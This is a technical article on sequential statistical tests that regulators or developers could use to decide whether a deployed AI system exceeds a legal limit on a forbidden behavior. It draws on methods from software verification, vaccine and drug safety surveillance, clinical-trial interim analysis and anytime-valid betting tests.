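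The other possibility is to put the limit at the top of the gap and make the operator prove compliance. *agent-risk* (2026) describes a test of this kind for whether a changed AI agent remains safe enough. The test certifies an agent only when the evidence for a low rate of harm reaches ln(1/alpha), so an agent at or above the highest tolerable rate has a probability of at most alpha of being certified. This guarantee holds even if episodes are not independent, as long as the probability of harm in each one, given the earlier episodes, is at least the highest tolerable rate. With the running example's error probabilities, a limit of 10 per 100,000 and a target of 5 per 100,000, an operator at the target would need about 249,000 conversations on average and would still fail one time in ten. A system at 13 per 100,000 would almost never pass.

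### Checking software by random runs

Computer scientists who verify software and hardware have long dealt with this gap. The systems they check often behave partly at random, and the requirement is stated as a probability, for example that a network delivers a message within five seconds at least 99% of the time. Exact methods calculate that probability from a complete mathematical model of the system, but this becomes impractical when the system is complex.

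In 2002, Younes and Simmons proposed using sampling instead, in *Probabilistic Verification of Discrete Event Systems Using Acceptance Sampling*. A simulator generates random runs of the system, a program checks whether each run has the desired property, and the SPRT uses the yes-or-no results to reach a decision. This approach, called statistical model checking, requires only sample runs, not knowledge of how the system produces them. That makes it attractive for language models, which have far too many possible states to list.

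Younes and Simmons call the gap an "indifference region." It extends a distance delta on either side of the required probability, and they guarantee the error probabilities only outside it. Inside the region, the true probability is close enough to the threshold that the person running the test has agreed to accept either answer. According to the manual page *Statistical Model Checking*, a user of the software tool PRISM who selects the SPRT supplies delta along with the error probability. Regulators could adopt the same practice, although a software engineer chooses delta for a system whose failures are mostly the engineer's own problem, while an AI developer's failures affect other people.

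The method requires runs drawn from a definite probability distribution, and this requirement is also hard to meet when testing AI. If a PRISM model leaves some choices open, the probabilities of its runs are undefined, so PRISM resolves each choice uniformly at random and displays a warning. For a chatbot, the open choice is what users will ask. If an auditor fills this gap with invented prompts, the test gives a precise answer only about those prompts.

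The checker may also be unable to generate more runs on demand. *Probabilistic Verification for “Black-Box” Systems* covers this case, in which the checker can still draw conclusions but no longer has full control over the probability of error. This applies to an auditor who receives a fixed archive of logs and cannot keep sampling live traffic or query the model.

Younes and Simmons also adapted the test for checks that sometimes misclassify a run. They calculate the range of observed rates possible under each hypothesis, and stop only if the likelihood ratio crosses a boundary even under the least favorable values in those ranges. This requirement is very hard to meet for rare behaviors. If a grader might wrongly flag one in 10,000 harmless conversations, a system at the limit could have an observed rate of 20 per 100,000, the same as an accurately graded system at p1. The adapted test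 could then almost never declare a breach.

### The maximized test in vaccine safety

The choice of p1 also matters when a system is much worse or only a little worse than the overseer expected. If an overseer worried about a disastrous failure sets p1 at 100 per 100,000, a system at 20 per 100,000, double the limit, passes about 93% of the time. Vaccine researchers faced the same difficulty, because nobody knows in advance how much a new vaccine might raise the risk of a rare side effect.

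Martin Kulldorff and colleagues developed the maximized SPRT, or MaxSPRT, to avoid naming a single p1. It uses whichever rate above p0 fits the data best at the time. If c is the number of events so far and μ is the number expected at p0, the version for rare events uses

ln LR = c × ln(c/μ) − (c − μ) when c is greater than μ, and 0 otherwise.

After 50,000 conversations at a limit of 10 per 100,000, μ is 5. With 14 violations, the best-fitting rate is 28 per 100,000 and the formula gives 5.41. The ordinary SPRT with p1 set at 20 per 100,000 gives 4.70 for the same record.

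The figure is higher because the alternative was chosen after seeing the data, not because there is more evidence. Choosing this way always makes the ratio at least as large as for any alternative above p0 chosen beforehand, so Wald's boundary no longer limits false declarations to 1%. The overseer has to calculate a higher boundary numerically for a planned maximum length of surveillance. *ICPE 2018 Sequential and SequentialDesign Workshop* (2018), a presentation from the US drug-monitoring program Sentinel Initiative, explains that drug-safety researchers do this with exact probabilities. Another remedy is to average the likelihood ratio over many possible values of p1 instead of picking the best one.

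The maximized ratio can also be too sensitive to a very early event. If the first graded conversation contains a violation, μ is 0.0001 and the formula gives 8.2, far above 4.50. An ordinary SPRT would add 0.693. *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal* (2015) gives exact boundaries for tests that require a minimum number of events before signaling or that start after a delay. Either requirement would suit an overseer who doesn't want to accuse a developer over a single conversation.

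MaxSPRT has no lower boundary, because a vaccine that seems safe remains in use and researchers want to keep watching it. According to the same article, the length of surveillance for a safe product matters less than the power to detect a problem and the time needed to detect it. The priorities are similar for a deployed AI system, though grading each additional conversation costs money, and a long good record can delay the detection of a later rise in the behavior's rate.

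The method suits AI limits better than vaccine monitoring in one respect. The version for rare events assumes that the background rate is known with certainty, as *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* (2022) points out. Vaccine researchers have to estimate that rate from historical records, and an error in the estimate looks like a harmful or protective effect. With a legal limit on AI behavior, p0 is written in the rule and doesn't have to be estimated.

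The method has a substantial record in medicine. The Vaccine Safety Datalink, a US network of health-care organizations, began routine near-real-time surveillance in 2005. Before that, its researchers had reconstructed what weekly data would have revealed about past vaccines. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* reports that the reconstruction fairly easily detected the link between an early rotavirus vaccine and intussusception, a dangerous folding of the bowel. *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* describes a trial of MaxSPRT on drugs, using six years of data from about eight million health-plan members. The trial found the known risks of four out of five drugs and gave no signal for two drugs included as negative controls. Seven drugs are too few to estimate how often the method errs in general.

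One signal from the Datalink's surveillance concerned MMRV, a combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox. Researchers alerted the US vaccine advisory committee to preliminary evidence that young children had more fever-related convulsions after MMRV than after separate MMR and chickenpox injections. *Issues in pediatric vaccine-preventable diseases in low- to middle-income countries* reports that a fuller comparison found 4.3 extra convulsions per 10,000 doses (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 5.6), or about one per 2,300 doses, 7 to 10 days after vaccination.

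The fuller comparison was necessary because an early signal rests on small numbers, so researchers can do little to adjust for other differences between the groups. For this reason, *Post-approval safety studies of vaccines in pregnancy* recommends following such a signal with a large, well-designed study. Even after researchers confirmed the extra convulsions, an expert panel still favored MMRV as the first dose for young children because it judged that the benefits greatly outweighed the risk.

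## Group-sequential designs for scheduled inspections

An overseer who gets a report once a quarter cannot update a test after every conversation. Medical statisticians developed group-sequential designs for a similar situation, in which a committee reviews a trial every few months. The overseer plans a limited number of looks at the data and sets one limit on the total chance of a false declaration across all of them. Suppose that in the running example each quarterly report adds 50,000 graded conversations. Over a year, the overseer looks four times and sees 200,000 conversations in total. A system exactly at the limit would average 5 violations by the first look, 10 by the second, 15 by the third and 20 by the fourth.

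### Measuring progress in conversations

The cut-off at each look depends on how much of the planned evidence has been collected. DeMets and Lan (1994), in *Interim Analysis*, define the information fraction as the information observed so far divided by the total expected at the end. In the running example, this fraction is the number of graded conversations divided by 200,000, so it is 0.25 at the first look, after 50,000 conversations.

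Calendar time is a poor substitute for the number of conversations because reports vary in size. If the first two quarters brought only 20,000 conversations, half the year would have passed with only a tenth of the evidence collected. The overlap in data between looks determines how much risk of error each look adds, and it also depends on the number of conversations, not the months between looks. Proschan, Lan and Wittes (2006), in *Statistical Monitoring of Clinical Trials*, allow a committee to spread its error allowance over calendar time, but the committee must still calculate the cut-offs from the amount of data.

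Scheduling looks by the number of violations would make their timing depend on the result the overseer is testing, since looks would come sooner whenever the count ran high. Survival trials avoid this problem when they measure information in deaths, because the total number of deaths doesn't reveal which treatment is better.

### Pocock and O'Brien-Fleming boundaries

The two classic designs express each cut-off as a z-score, the number of standard deviations between the observed result and the one expected under the null hypothesis. A single test at the two-sided 5% level, which allows for departures in either direction, needs a z-score of 1.96. With five equally spaced looks the cut-offs are:

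| Look | Pocock | O'Brien-Fleming |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.413 | 4.56 |
| 2 | 2.413 | 3.23 |
| 3 | 2.413 | 2.63 |
| 4 | 2.413 | 2.28 |
| 5 | 2.413 | 2.04 |

With five looks, Pocock's cut-off is the same at every look and corresponds to a significance level of about 1.6%. O'Brien and Fleming's cut-off is 2.04 × √(5/k) at look k, so stopping at the first look requires very strong evidence, while the cut-off at the last look is only slightly stricter than that of a single test.

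Pocock's design makes it easier to stop early, but a z-score of 2.2 at the final look, which would be significant in a single test, is not significant under this design. It also needs a larger maximum sample. For a survival trial with ten looks, *The Anytime-Valid Logrank Test* (2020) gives a maximum of 245 deaths with Pocock-type cut-offs and 205 with O'Brien-Fleming ones. O'Brien and Fleming's design makes it harder to stop early on, when events are few and, as DeMets and Lan point out, the first patients may not resemble later ones. The first users of a new AI model may also be atypical. But if the behavior does serious harm, requiring near-certainty at the first inspection is hard to defend.

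### The running example in whole violations

The bell-curve approximation behind z-scores is inaccurate for counts when only 5 or 10 violations are expected. In the running example, where only an excess counts as a breach and alpha is 1%, O'Brien and Fleming's method with this approximation gives cut-offs of 16, 21, 26 and 31 violations. A system at the limit actually has about a 1.6% chance of reaching one of them.

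The remedy is to add up exact probabilities from the binomial distribution, or from the Poisson distribution, which is almost identical for rare events. *Exact group sequential designs for two-arm experiments with Poisson distributed outcome variables* describes the growth of such methods as a way to rely less on approximations. A large trial of a rotavirus vaccine used an exact method to watch for intussusception, a bowel disorder that an earlier rotavirus vaccine had caused. According to *Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine*, the researchers calculated the smallest number of cases in the vaccine group that would be a significant excess for each possible total.

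Exact Poisson calculations give these cut-offs for declaring a breach:

| Conversations graded | Violations expected at the limit | Pocock-type cut-off | O'Brien-Fleming-type cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 5 | 13 | 17 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 20 | 22 |
| 150,000 | 15 | 27 | 27 |
| 200,000 | 20 | 33 | 32 |

In the O'Brien-Fleming column, the cut-off is always 12 violations above the expected number. The final cut-off of 32 is the same as for a single test of 200,000 conversations. The cut-offs in either column keep the chance of a false declaration over the whole year just under 1%.

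The two types of cut-off differ in how quickly an overseer finds a breach. For a system at double the limit, Pocock-type cut-offs require about 125,000 conversations on average, counting a missed breach as the full 200,000, and miss the breach 10.2% of the time. O'Brien-Fleming-type cut-offs require 144,000 on average and miss it 8.2% of the time. The difference in speed is greatest for systems far above the limit. At triple the limit, the first look detects the breach 73% of the time with Pocock-type cut-offs and 34% of the time with O'Brien-Fleming-type cut-offs.

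### When the inspections move

Both classic designs require the overseer to fix the number and spacing of looks in advance. This requirement proved awkward in the Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial, which tested the drug propranolol on 3,837 patients. Its monitoring committee had planned seven meetings with O'Brien-Fleming cut-offs. At the sixth, the z-score for deaths was 2.82 against a cut-off of 2.23, and after long discussion the committee stopped the trial almost a year early. Critics noted that the meetings were scheduled by date, so the number of deaths between them varied, and asked what the cut-offs would have been if the committee had added a meeting.

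The answer came from Lan and DeMets (1983), in *Discrete sequential boundaries for clinical trials*. The overseer chooses a spending function in advance, which states how much of alpha may have been used by each information fraction t. Two common choices imitate the classic designs:

Pocock type: α(t) = α × ln(1 + (e − 1)t)

O'Brien-Fleming type: α(t) = 2 × [1 − Φ(z/√t)]

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x, and z is the value it exceeds with probability α/2, or 2.576 when α is 1%. By the halfway point, the Pocock type has used 0.62 percentage points of the 1%, and the O'Brien-Fleming type only 0.03.

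At each look, the overseer calculates t, reads off the allowance, and finds the lowest cut-off that keeps the cumulative chance of a false declaration within that allowance. Suppose the first report contains 30,000 conversations and the second brings the total to 120,000. With Pocock-type spending, the allowance at the first look is 0.23%. A system at the limit has a 0.38% chance of 9 or more violations and a 0.11% chance of 10 or more, so the cut-off is 10. At the second look, the allowance rises to 0.71% and the cut-off is 22. The overseer can do both calculations without knowing when the next report will come.

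The overseer still has to set the planned total of 200,000 in advance. If conversations arrive faster than expected, the whole allowance may be used up before the year ends. An operator who controls the size of the reports could cause this, so the rule should also set how many conversations graders label.

### Stopping early for compliance

Without a lower cut-off, nearly every complying system goes through all four looks. A futility boundary lets the overseer stop early when the test is unlikely to end in a declared breach. In the running example, the overseer could use the O'Brien-Fleming-type cut-offs and also stop if there are 10 or fewer violations after 100,000 conversations or 20 or fewer after 150,000. For a system at the limit, this reduces the average sample from almost 200,000 conversations to about 125,000. The chance of missing a system at double the limit rises only from 8.2%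 to 9.2%.

Stopping early at a low count only slightly reduces the chance of detecting a breach, because bad systems rarely have low counts. A system at double the limit has 10 or fewer violations after 100,000 conversations only about 1% of the time. If it had 10 and testing continued, it would still reach a breach cut-off 36% of the time. As with the SPRT's lower boundary, stopping this way does not show that the system complies.

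Stopping early for compliance also prevents a few false declarations of breach, so a designer could lower the breach cut-offs slightly and still keep alpha at 1%. Proschan and colleagues advise against this. Committees tend to treat futility boundaries as advice, and if the breach cut-offs assume those boundaries are obeyed, a committee that continues anyway exceeds alpha. An overseer has the same reason to set the breach cut-offs independently of the compliance stops, since new complaints could justify continuing after a low count.

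### Results that arrive after the decision

Graders may still have a backlog when the overseer decides. If the count has reached a cut-off, clean conversations graded later don't cancel the result, because the design has already counted that crossing as a possible error. DeMets and Lan accept this argument but acknowledge that it makes clinicians and even statisticians uncomfortable. If the committee prefers to continue, DeMets and Lan would treat the error allowance used so far as unspent and recalculate the later cut-offs. This doesn't raise the overall chance of error, since the more lenient cut-offs apply only to records that had already crossed one.

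Corrections to old labels cause more trouble. Suppose an overseer declares a breach after finding 22 violations in 100,000 conversations, and the operator then shows that two of them were harmless. The corrected count of 20 would not have reached the O'Brien-Fleming-type cut-off. *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* notes that spending functions assume that data from earlier tests stay unchanged. A rule can largely avoid the problem by letting the operator contest labels before each look and allowing no changes afterward.

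### A scandal between inspections

Suppose a newspaper prints transcripts of the forbidden behavior after graders have labeled 80,000 conversations, and politicians demand an immediate inspection. Alpha spending permits an extra look, but *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs* states that the timing of the looks must be independent of the observed results.

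The timing of the extra look is often independent of the graders' count. If graders sample 1% of traffic, the newspaper's transcripts probably come from the other 99%, and would have appeared whether the count was high or low. With Pocock-type spending, the cut-off for the extra look at 80,000 conversations is 17. This look uses up some of the allowance, so the cut-off at 100,000 rises from 20 to 21.

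The method fails if someone who knows the running count chooses when to inspect. Suppose the overseer plans one inspection during the year but leaves the date open. With Pocock-type spending, the cut-off for declaring a breach is 13, 20, 26 or 32 violations in the first, second, third or fourth quarter. If the date is fixed beforehand, the chance of falsely declaring a breach is less than 1%. But if an insider checks the count every quarter and calls for the inspection only when the count has reached the cut-off, the chance over the year is about 1.3%. Daily checks would raise it further.

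Published studies of data-prompted looks found mostly small effects. Lan and DeMets doubled the number of remaining looks whenever the z-score came within 20% of the cut-off, and the type I error rate hardly changed. In 1992 Proschan, Follmann and Waclawiw deliberately chose look times to inflate the error rate. The 2006 textbook reports that they could raise it by no more than about a tenth, for example from 1% to 1.1%. DeMets and Lan's account of the same study says that the worst case could double it, though not with the usual spending functions. These studies chose look times using the results of earlier looks. The insider has a greater advantage, having already seen the data that the new look will include.

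An overseer who suspects a leak can still switch to a new test by using the conditional rejection probability principle. Brannath and Fischer (2026) explain in *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* that the principle works even when the data determine the time of the look. The overseer calculates the chance that the original plan would go on to declare a breach, given the count so far and a true rate exactly at the limit. That chance becomes the error allowance for any new test on fresh conversations. Averaged over all possible data up to that point, these chances equal the original alpha, so the overall probability of a false alarm stays within 1%.

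For example, suppose an overseer using the O'Brien-Fleming-type cut-offs finds 15 violations after 80,000 conversations, when a system at the limit would average 8. From there, the original plan would falsely declare a breach about 12% of the time if the system were exactly at the limit. The overseer can replace that plan with a test of 30,000 new conversations that declares a breach at 6 or more violations, which would happen 8.4% of the time for a system at the limit. The new test would finish much sooner, but it would detect a system at double the limit only 55% of the time, compared with about 95% if the original plan ran to its end.

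Conversations held after the scandal may be the wrong ones to test, because the developer will probably have changed the model within days. If the operator keeps its logs, the overseer can instead draw a random sample of ungraded conversations from before the scandal. A rule that hides the running count from everyone who can request an inspection can also reduce the risk of leaks.

### Scheduled looks or continuous tests

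Continuous testing is faster if the data are available. Silva and Kulldorff proved in *Continuous versus group sequential analysis for post-market drug and vaccine safety surveillance* that for every group-sequential design, some continuous design is uniformly better. A violation count cannot fall, so the overseer can declare a breach as soon as it reaches the cut-off for the next scheduled inspection. This leaves both error rates unchanged. For a system at double the limit, it shortens the O'Brien-Fleming-type plan from 144,000 conversations to about 131,000 on average. The SPRT needs between 99,000 and 115,000 but has no maximum length.

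Some continuous methods detect real effects less often than scheduled looks do. In *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials*, Sokolova and Sokolov (2026) simulated a trial with five planned looks. The group-sequential test detected a real effect 87% of the time, compared with 69% for a test based on an e-process (a running measure of evidence that stays valid whenever someone checks it). Silva and Kulldorff's better design keeps to a planned maximum, whereas an e-process also protects an overseer who may continue indefinitely, which reduces the chance of detection. *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference* (2026) reports that existing methods of this kind often need nearly twice the sample of a single planned test to match its chance of detection, though the paper's own alternative needs only about 2% more.

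The strongest recent argument for continuous methods comes from software releases. In 2026 Lindon, of Netflix, described "canary tests", in which a company gives an update to a small random group of devices and watches their performance in real time. Harm to users accumulates while a faulty version is live, so he considers continuous tests clearly superior to a few planned looks. The argument also applies to an AI developer monitoring its own model, because the developer has live logs and can quickly reverse an update. It applies less well to a regulator who receives quarterly reports, because a continuous test cannot detect a breach before the data arrive. This regulator would gain more from monthly reports than from a different test. South Korea's surveillance of COVID-19 vaccines used a continuous method, MaxSPRT, but tested monthly, according to *Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine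 Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea*.

More frequent looks also take more work to administer if each one involves closing the labels, hearing objections and convening a committee. Software can update a continuous test with almost no effort, but the operator may then want to contest a label on any day of the year. Scheduling the looks on four fixed dates limits the work of handling these objections.

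Scheduled designs are also easier to explain. A license can list four inspection dates and a threshold for each, and an operator can check the result by counting. Sokolova and Sokolov note that regulators understand group-sequential methods well and have little experience with e-values. An even simpler scheme, named after Richard Peto, uses a very strict significance level at every early look and the ordinary one at the end. *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* gives the usual levels as 0.1% and 5%.

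## Tests that stay valid whenever they are checked

Every group-sequential plan has a last look. If the count is two violations short of the cut-off after the planned 200,000 conversations, the overseer cannot simply grade another 50,000, because the error allowance is used up. A deployed AI system has no natural last look, and a complaint, a budget cut or a new version could end the observation unpredictably. Some tests let the overseer check after every conversation, stop for any reason and continue for as long as they like, all under a single limit on false declarations. In *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022) explain these tests through a story about gambling and report that interest in them has grown quickly since about 2017.

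### Betting against compliance

A hypothetical gambler suspects that a system exceeds its limit of 10 violations per 100,000 conversations. The gambler starts with $1 and, before each conversation is graded, may bet that it will contain a violation. The odds are 9,999 to 1, which is fair if the system is exactly at the limit. If the true rate is lower, the gambler loses money on average. As long as the system complies, no scheme for varying the stakes or choosing when to quit can make these bets profitable on average, so a gambler who gets rich has evidence that the system does not comply.

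Let x be 1 if the conversation contains a violation and 0 if it doesn't. Before seeing the conversation, the gambler chooses a number λ between 0 and 1/p0, which means staking a fraction λ × p0 of their wealth. The result multiplies the wealth by

1 + λ(x − p0)

If a violation has probability q, this factor averages 1 + λ(q − p0), which is at most 1 when q ≤ p0.

The gambler's wealth is an example of an e-process, a running measure of evidence that is never negative and has an expected value of at most 1 at any stopping time if the null hypothesis is true. A stopping time comes from any rule that uses only the observations so far to decide whether to stop, such as "stop after 1,000 conversations" or "stop at the second violation". Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald (2026) point out in *E-values as statistical evidence* that an expected value of at most 1 after each fixed number of observations is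 not enough, because someone could stop when the value happened to be large.

The test is to declare a breach when the wealth reaches 1/alpha, or $100 in the running example. The proof takes a few lines. Suppose the system complies, and the gambler quits on reaching $100 or after N conversations, whichever comes first. The expected wealth on quitting is at most $1. Since wealth is never negative, its expected value is also at least $100 times the probability of having reached $100. That probability is therefore at most 1/100. The argument works for every N, however large, so

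P(wealth ever reaches 1/alpha) ≤ alpha

This is Ville's inequality, after the mathematician Jean Ville, who published it in 1939.

### The likelihood ratio as a bet

The guarantee holds for any betting strategy, but a gambler who makes very small bets would take years to reach $100. A gambler who thinks the true rate is 20 per 100,000 expects each dollar staked to return two. Maximizing expected wealth would therefore mean staking everything on every conversation, and the gambler would go broke at the first conversation without a violation. Ramdas and colleagues recommend maximizing the average logarithm of wealth instead, which gives the fastest long-run growth.

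In the running example, the best bet by this standard is about 0.01% of current wealth on each conversation. A violation then doubles the wealth, and a clean conversation reduces it by about 0.01%. These are the factors in the SPRT's likelihood ratio, so the ratio is the wealth of a gambler who bets on p1. Unlike the SPRT, this test has no lower boundary, so it can run forever without declaring anything.

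For a system at double the limit, the logarithm of wealth rises by an average of 0.0000386 per conversation. Reaching ln 100, or 4.61, therefore takes about 119,000 conversations on average, ignoring overshoot. Including overshoot raises the average to about 126,000 and lowers the chance of a false declaration for a system at the limit to about 0.8%. The fixed plan of 186,000 conversations detects a system at double the limit 90% of the time. The betting test detects it only about 80% of the time within that many conversations, but the test can continue and will eventually detect the system.

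Wealth can also fall. If it reaches $40 and then drops to $3, the later conversations have weakened the case. The overseer may still report the peak, because 1 divided by the highest wealth so far, here 2.5%, is a valid p-value at any time. (A p-value is the smallest alpha at which a test would reject the null hypothesis.) Low wealth does not show that the system complies, because a gambler who never bets keeps exactly $1 whatever the system does.

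If the grading budget runs out when the betting wealth is $60, the overseer can improve the chance of detection by using a random draw to decide whether to declare a breach. *Randomized and Exchangeable Improvements of Markov's, Chebyshev's and Chernoff's Inequalities* (2023) strengthens Ville's inequality to allow this final draw as part of the test. With $60, the overseer could declare a breach with 60% probability and still keep the overall chance of a false declaration at 1%. A regulator would probably struggle to defend a fine on that basis, but the method might be adequate for deciding which systems to investigate.

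### Validity without independence

The proof requires only that, for each conversation, the probability of a violation given everything that happened before is at most p0. This probability can vary with the hour, the user or the topic, and it can depend on earlier results, so conversations don't have to be independent. Independence would be hard to justify because, as Xie notes, users adapt to a model's earlier replies and its tools create feedback loops.

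The condition is still demanding. Suppose violations come in bursts of five, because a user who finds a way around the safeguards immediately uses it four more times. Bursts start at a rate of 2 per 100,000 conversations, so the long-run violation rate is exactly 10 per 100,000. But right after the first violation in a burst, the probability of another is close to 1. Each burst multiplies the gambler's wealth by about 32, and the test would eventually declare a breach about 32% of the time, even though the system complies on average.

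This test therefore enforces the strictest reading of the limit, in which the rate must never exceed p0, even briefly. It does not protect a system that complies only on average since deployment from being falsely declared in violation. If the overseer picks test cases in response to earlier failures, the rate that must stay within p0 is the rate on those cases, not on ordinary traffic.

### When nobody can name p1

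A bet suited to a rate of 20 per 100,000 works poorly against a smaller breach. If the system's true rate is 13 per 100,000, the gambler's wealth tends to shrink and has at most a 26% chance of ever reaching $100. To avoid depending on a single guess, the gambler can divide the opening dollar among several bets. The total is still an e-process because an average of e-processes is also an e-process. This table compares a single bet on 20 per 100,000 with bets of 25 cents each on rates of 13, 20, 40 and 100 per 100,000.

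| True rate per 100,000 | Average conversations, single bet | Average conversations, four bets |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | Usually never detected | 1.46 million |
| 20 | 119,000 | 155,000 |
| 40 | 26,000 | 23,500 |
| 100 | 7,800 | 4,300 |

These figures leave out overshoot, and the last column also leaves out any gains from the three bets further from the truth. Because the money is split four ways, the best bet starts with a quarter of it and has to grow to 400 times its initial size instead of 100. If the true rate is double the limit, this takes up to 36,000 more conversations.

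All four bets could still miss a system with a rate of 11 per 100,000. The gambler can fix this by spreading the dollar over every rate above 10, as a Bayesian would with a prior distribution. The test will then eventually detect any constant rate above the limit. But as the test goes on, only bets on rates closer and closer to the true one grow about as fast as a bet on the true rate itself, and those bets hold a shrinking share of the original dollar.

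Another option is to adapt the bets by setting λ before each conversation based on the violation rate so far. Early bets are poorly informed, especially for rare behaviors, since 10,000 conversations may contain only one or two violations. The gambler must also hold back some wealth from each bet, because wealth that reaches zero can never recover.

Both methods are valid because the gambler places each bet before seeing the result. Ramdas and colleagues warn against running many strategies and reporting only the most profitable, a practice they call "e-hacking". MaxSPRT's higher boundary corrects for a similar choice made after seeing the data.

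### Reporting a range for the rate

An operator or a journalist may care more about the actual violation rate than about a gambler's wealth. A confidence sequence gives a range for that rate, which the overseer recalculates after every conversation. For a 99% confidence sequence, the probability that all of these ranges contain the true rate is at least 99%. An ordinary 99% confidence interval gives this assurance only for a single planned sample.

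To build the sequence, the overseer imagines a separate gambler betting against each possible rate. The range consists of all rates whose gamblers have less than $100. By Ville's inequality, the gambler betting against the true rate has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching $100, so the true rate probably never leaves the range.

In the next table, the observed rate stays at 20 per 100,000. Each gambler spreads the starting dollar over all possible rates, using an exponential distribution with an average of 10 per 100,000.

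| Conversations | Violations | 99% confidence sequence | Ordinary 99% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 10 | 5.2 to 51.0 | 7.4 to 42.8 |
| 100,000 | 20 | 7.9 to 40.7 | 10.4 to 34.7 |
| 200,000 | 40 | 10.5 to 34.1 | 12.8 to 29.7 |
| 500,000 | 100 | 13.3 to 28.6 | 15.2 to 25.8 |

The ordinary interval already excludes the limit of 10 after 100,000 conversations, but an overseer may rely on it only if they planned to check just once, at that point. The confidence sequence excludes the limit by 200,000 conversations, and the overseer can publish every row. This confidence sequence assumes a constant rate. If the rate varies, the overseer needs a different construction, such as one of those Ramdas and colleagues describe for the average rate so far.

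The choice of construction matters a great deal for rare behaviors. Mohandas (2026), in *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models*, uses a confidence sequence to decide whether a model's answers to one fixed prompt are invalid too often. With n answers and an error probability of δ, the upper end of the range is the observed rate plus

√( ln(2 × log₂(2n) / δ) / (2n) )

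This works for failures that occur in, say, a tenth of answers. But with δ at 1% and 100,000 observations, the margin is about 640 per 100,000, and reducing it to 10 per 100,000 would take more than 400 million observations. The formula allows for as much random variation as a 50% failure rate would produce, whereas the gamblers in the table take advantage of the much smaller variation in rare events.

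### Continuous monitoring in practice

In *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025) tried betting tests on machine-learning systems whose data changed over time. Their null hypothesis is that the expected error, given everything seen so far, never exceeds a limit. They set the limit at 10% and allowed a 10% chance of a false alarm. Their gambler bets nothing when the observed error rate is below the limit, bets more when it is far above the limit and varies little, and never stakes more than half the wealth.

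The researchers ran three experiments. In the first, an image classifier trained on photographs of animals and vehicles had to flag pictures of house numbers as foreign, while the researchers raised the share of house numbers step by step. In the second, a classifier trained on 11 years of satellite images listed likely land uses for images from the following five years, and an error meant the correct use was missing from the list. The third used about 12,000 readings from naval gas turbines, and a model trained on a healthy compressor became less accurate as the compressor wore out. In each experiment, they monitored many settings of the system's decision threshold in parallel and repeated the run 50 times.

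For comparison, they also tested a method that raised an alarm whenever the average error so far exceeded 10%. Some versions of both methods used only a recent window of observations. Delays are in time steps, with one observation per step, and "too many" means more false alarms than the permitted 10%.

| Experiment and window | Average error: mean delay | Average error: settings with too many false alarms | Betting: mean delay | Betting: settings with too many false alarms |
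|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers, no window | 408 | 4% | 563 | 0% |
| House numbers, last 50 | 77 | 71% | 349 | 0% |
| Satellite images, last 365 | 137 | 3% | 239 | 0% |
| Turbines, last 50 | 146 | 9% | 394 | 0% |

The betting test was slower in all four cases, but the comparison favors the simple average. Timans and colleagues count an alarm before the breach as a negative delay, so false alarms lower the average delay. When they switched abruptly to house numbers instead, betting was faster, with a mean delay of 91 steps against 104 for the simple average.

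The betting test produced no false alarms in any reported setting, although the design permitted them in up to 10% of runs. It was evidently more cautious than it needed to be, which explains some of the extra delay. The delays are a poor guide to how long the test would take with limits such as 10 per 100,000, because evidence accumulates far faster with a 10% limit, which is a thousand times higher.

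The guarantee requires errors scored between 0 and 1 and a correct label for each observation before the next bet. It also applies to each setting separately, not to all of them together. An overseer who monitors 20 behaviors has the same problem, because 20 tests at 1% each could give a complying developer up to a 20% chance of at least one false declaration. Raising the threshold for each behavior from $100 to $2,000 keeps that maximum at 1%. For a behavior at double its limit, this adds about 78,000 conversations to the average number needed before a declaration.

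A more serious weakness is that a long good record delays detection. Timans and colleagues show that the worst-case delay grows with the time before the breach begins. In the running example, suppose a system violates at 5 per 100,000 for its first million conversations and then at 20. With the fixed bet, the good period shrinks the gambler's dollar so much that detection takes about 1.8 million conversations after the rate rises, instead of 119,000. A gambler who stops betting while the overall average is below the limit keeps the dollar, but doesn't start betting again until 500,000 conversations after the rise. Basing the bets on a recent window shortens this wait without affecting the guarantee. Dropping old losses from the wealth does affect the guarantee. CUSUM does something similar and gives a different kind of assurance.

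The test can also have the gambler bet on compliance. If the system and its users never change, large enough winnings justify a lasting conclusion that the rate is within the limit. Timans and colleagues make no such claim for changing data, because a good record cannot rule out a later breach.

### The dispute over optional stopping

Suppose two overseers each find 20 violations in 100,000 conversations. The first had planned to grade exactly 100,000. The second ran an ordinary test every day and stopped at the first result significant at the 1% level. Statisticians have argued since the 1940s about whether the two overseers have the same evidence.

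Many Bayesians say they do. In both cases the record is about 48 times as probable at a rate of 20 per 100,000 as at 10. This ratio is the Bayes factor, the number by which a Bayesian multiplies the prior odds of a breach to get the new odds. The second overseer's plan to stop early does not affect it. *Rejection Odds and Rejection Ratios* (2015) concludes that even undisclosed optional stopping does no harm if the researcher uses the Bayes factor to assess the result.

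Chugg and colleagues retell a well-known story that Bayesians use to argue that evidence should not depend on data nobody observed. A statistician analyzes an engineer's voltage readings, then learns that her voltmeter could not read above 10. None of the readings had reached 10, but the statistician says the analysis must change because a higher reading would have been cut off. The engineer replies that she had a second meter for higher voltages, so the original analysis stands. The next day she discovers that the second meter was broken, and the statistician wants to change the analysis again. This seems absurd, because the readings never changed. An overseer's unused plans to stop on other days are much like the broken meter, since they don't change the observed data either.

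There is also a formal argument. In 1962, Allan Birnbaum gave a proof that two principles many frequentists find plausible together imply that evidence depends on the data only through the likelihoods. One principle is that a summary containing all the relevant information carries the same evidence as the full data. The other is that only the experiment performed counts, not others that might have been performed instead. Statisticians still dispute the proof.

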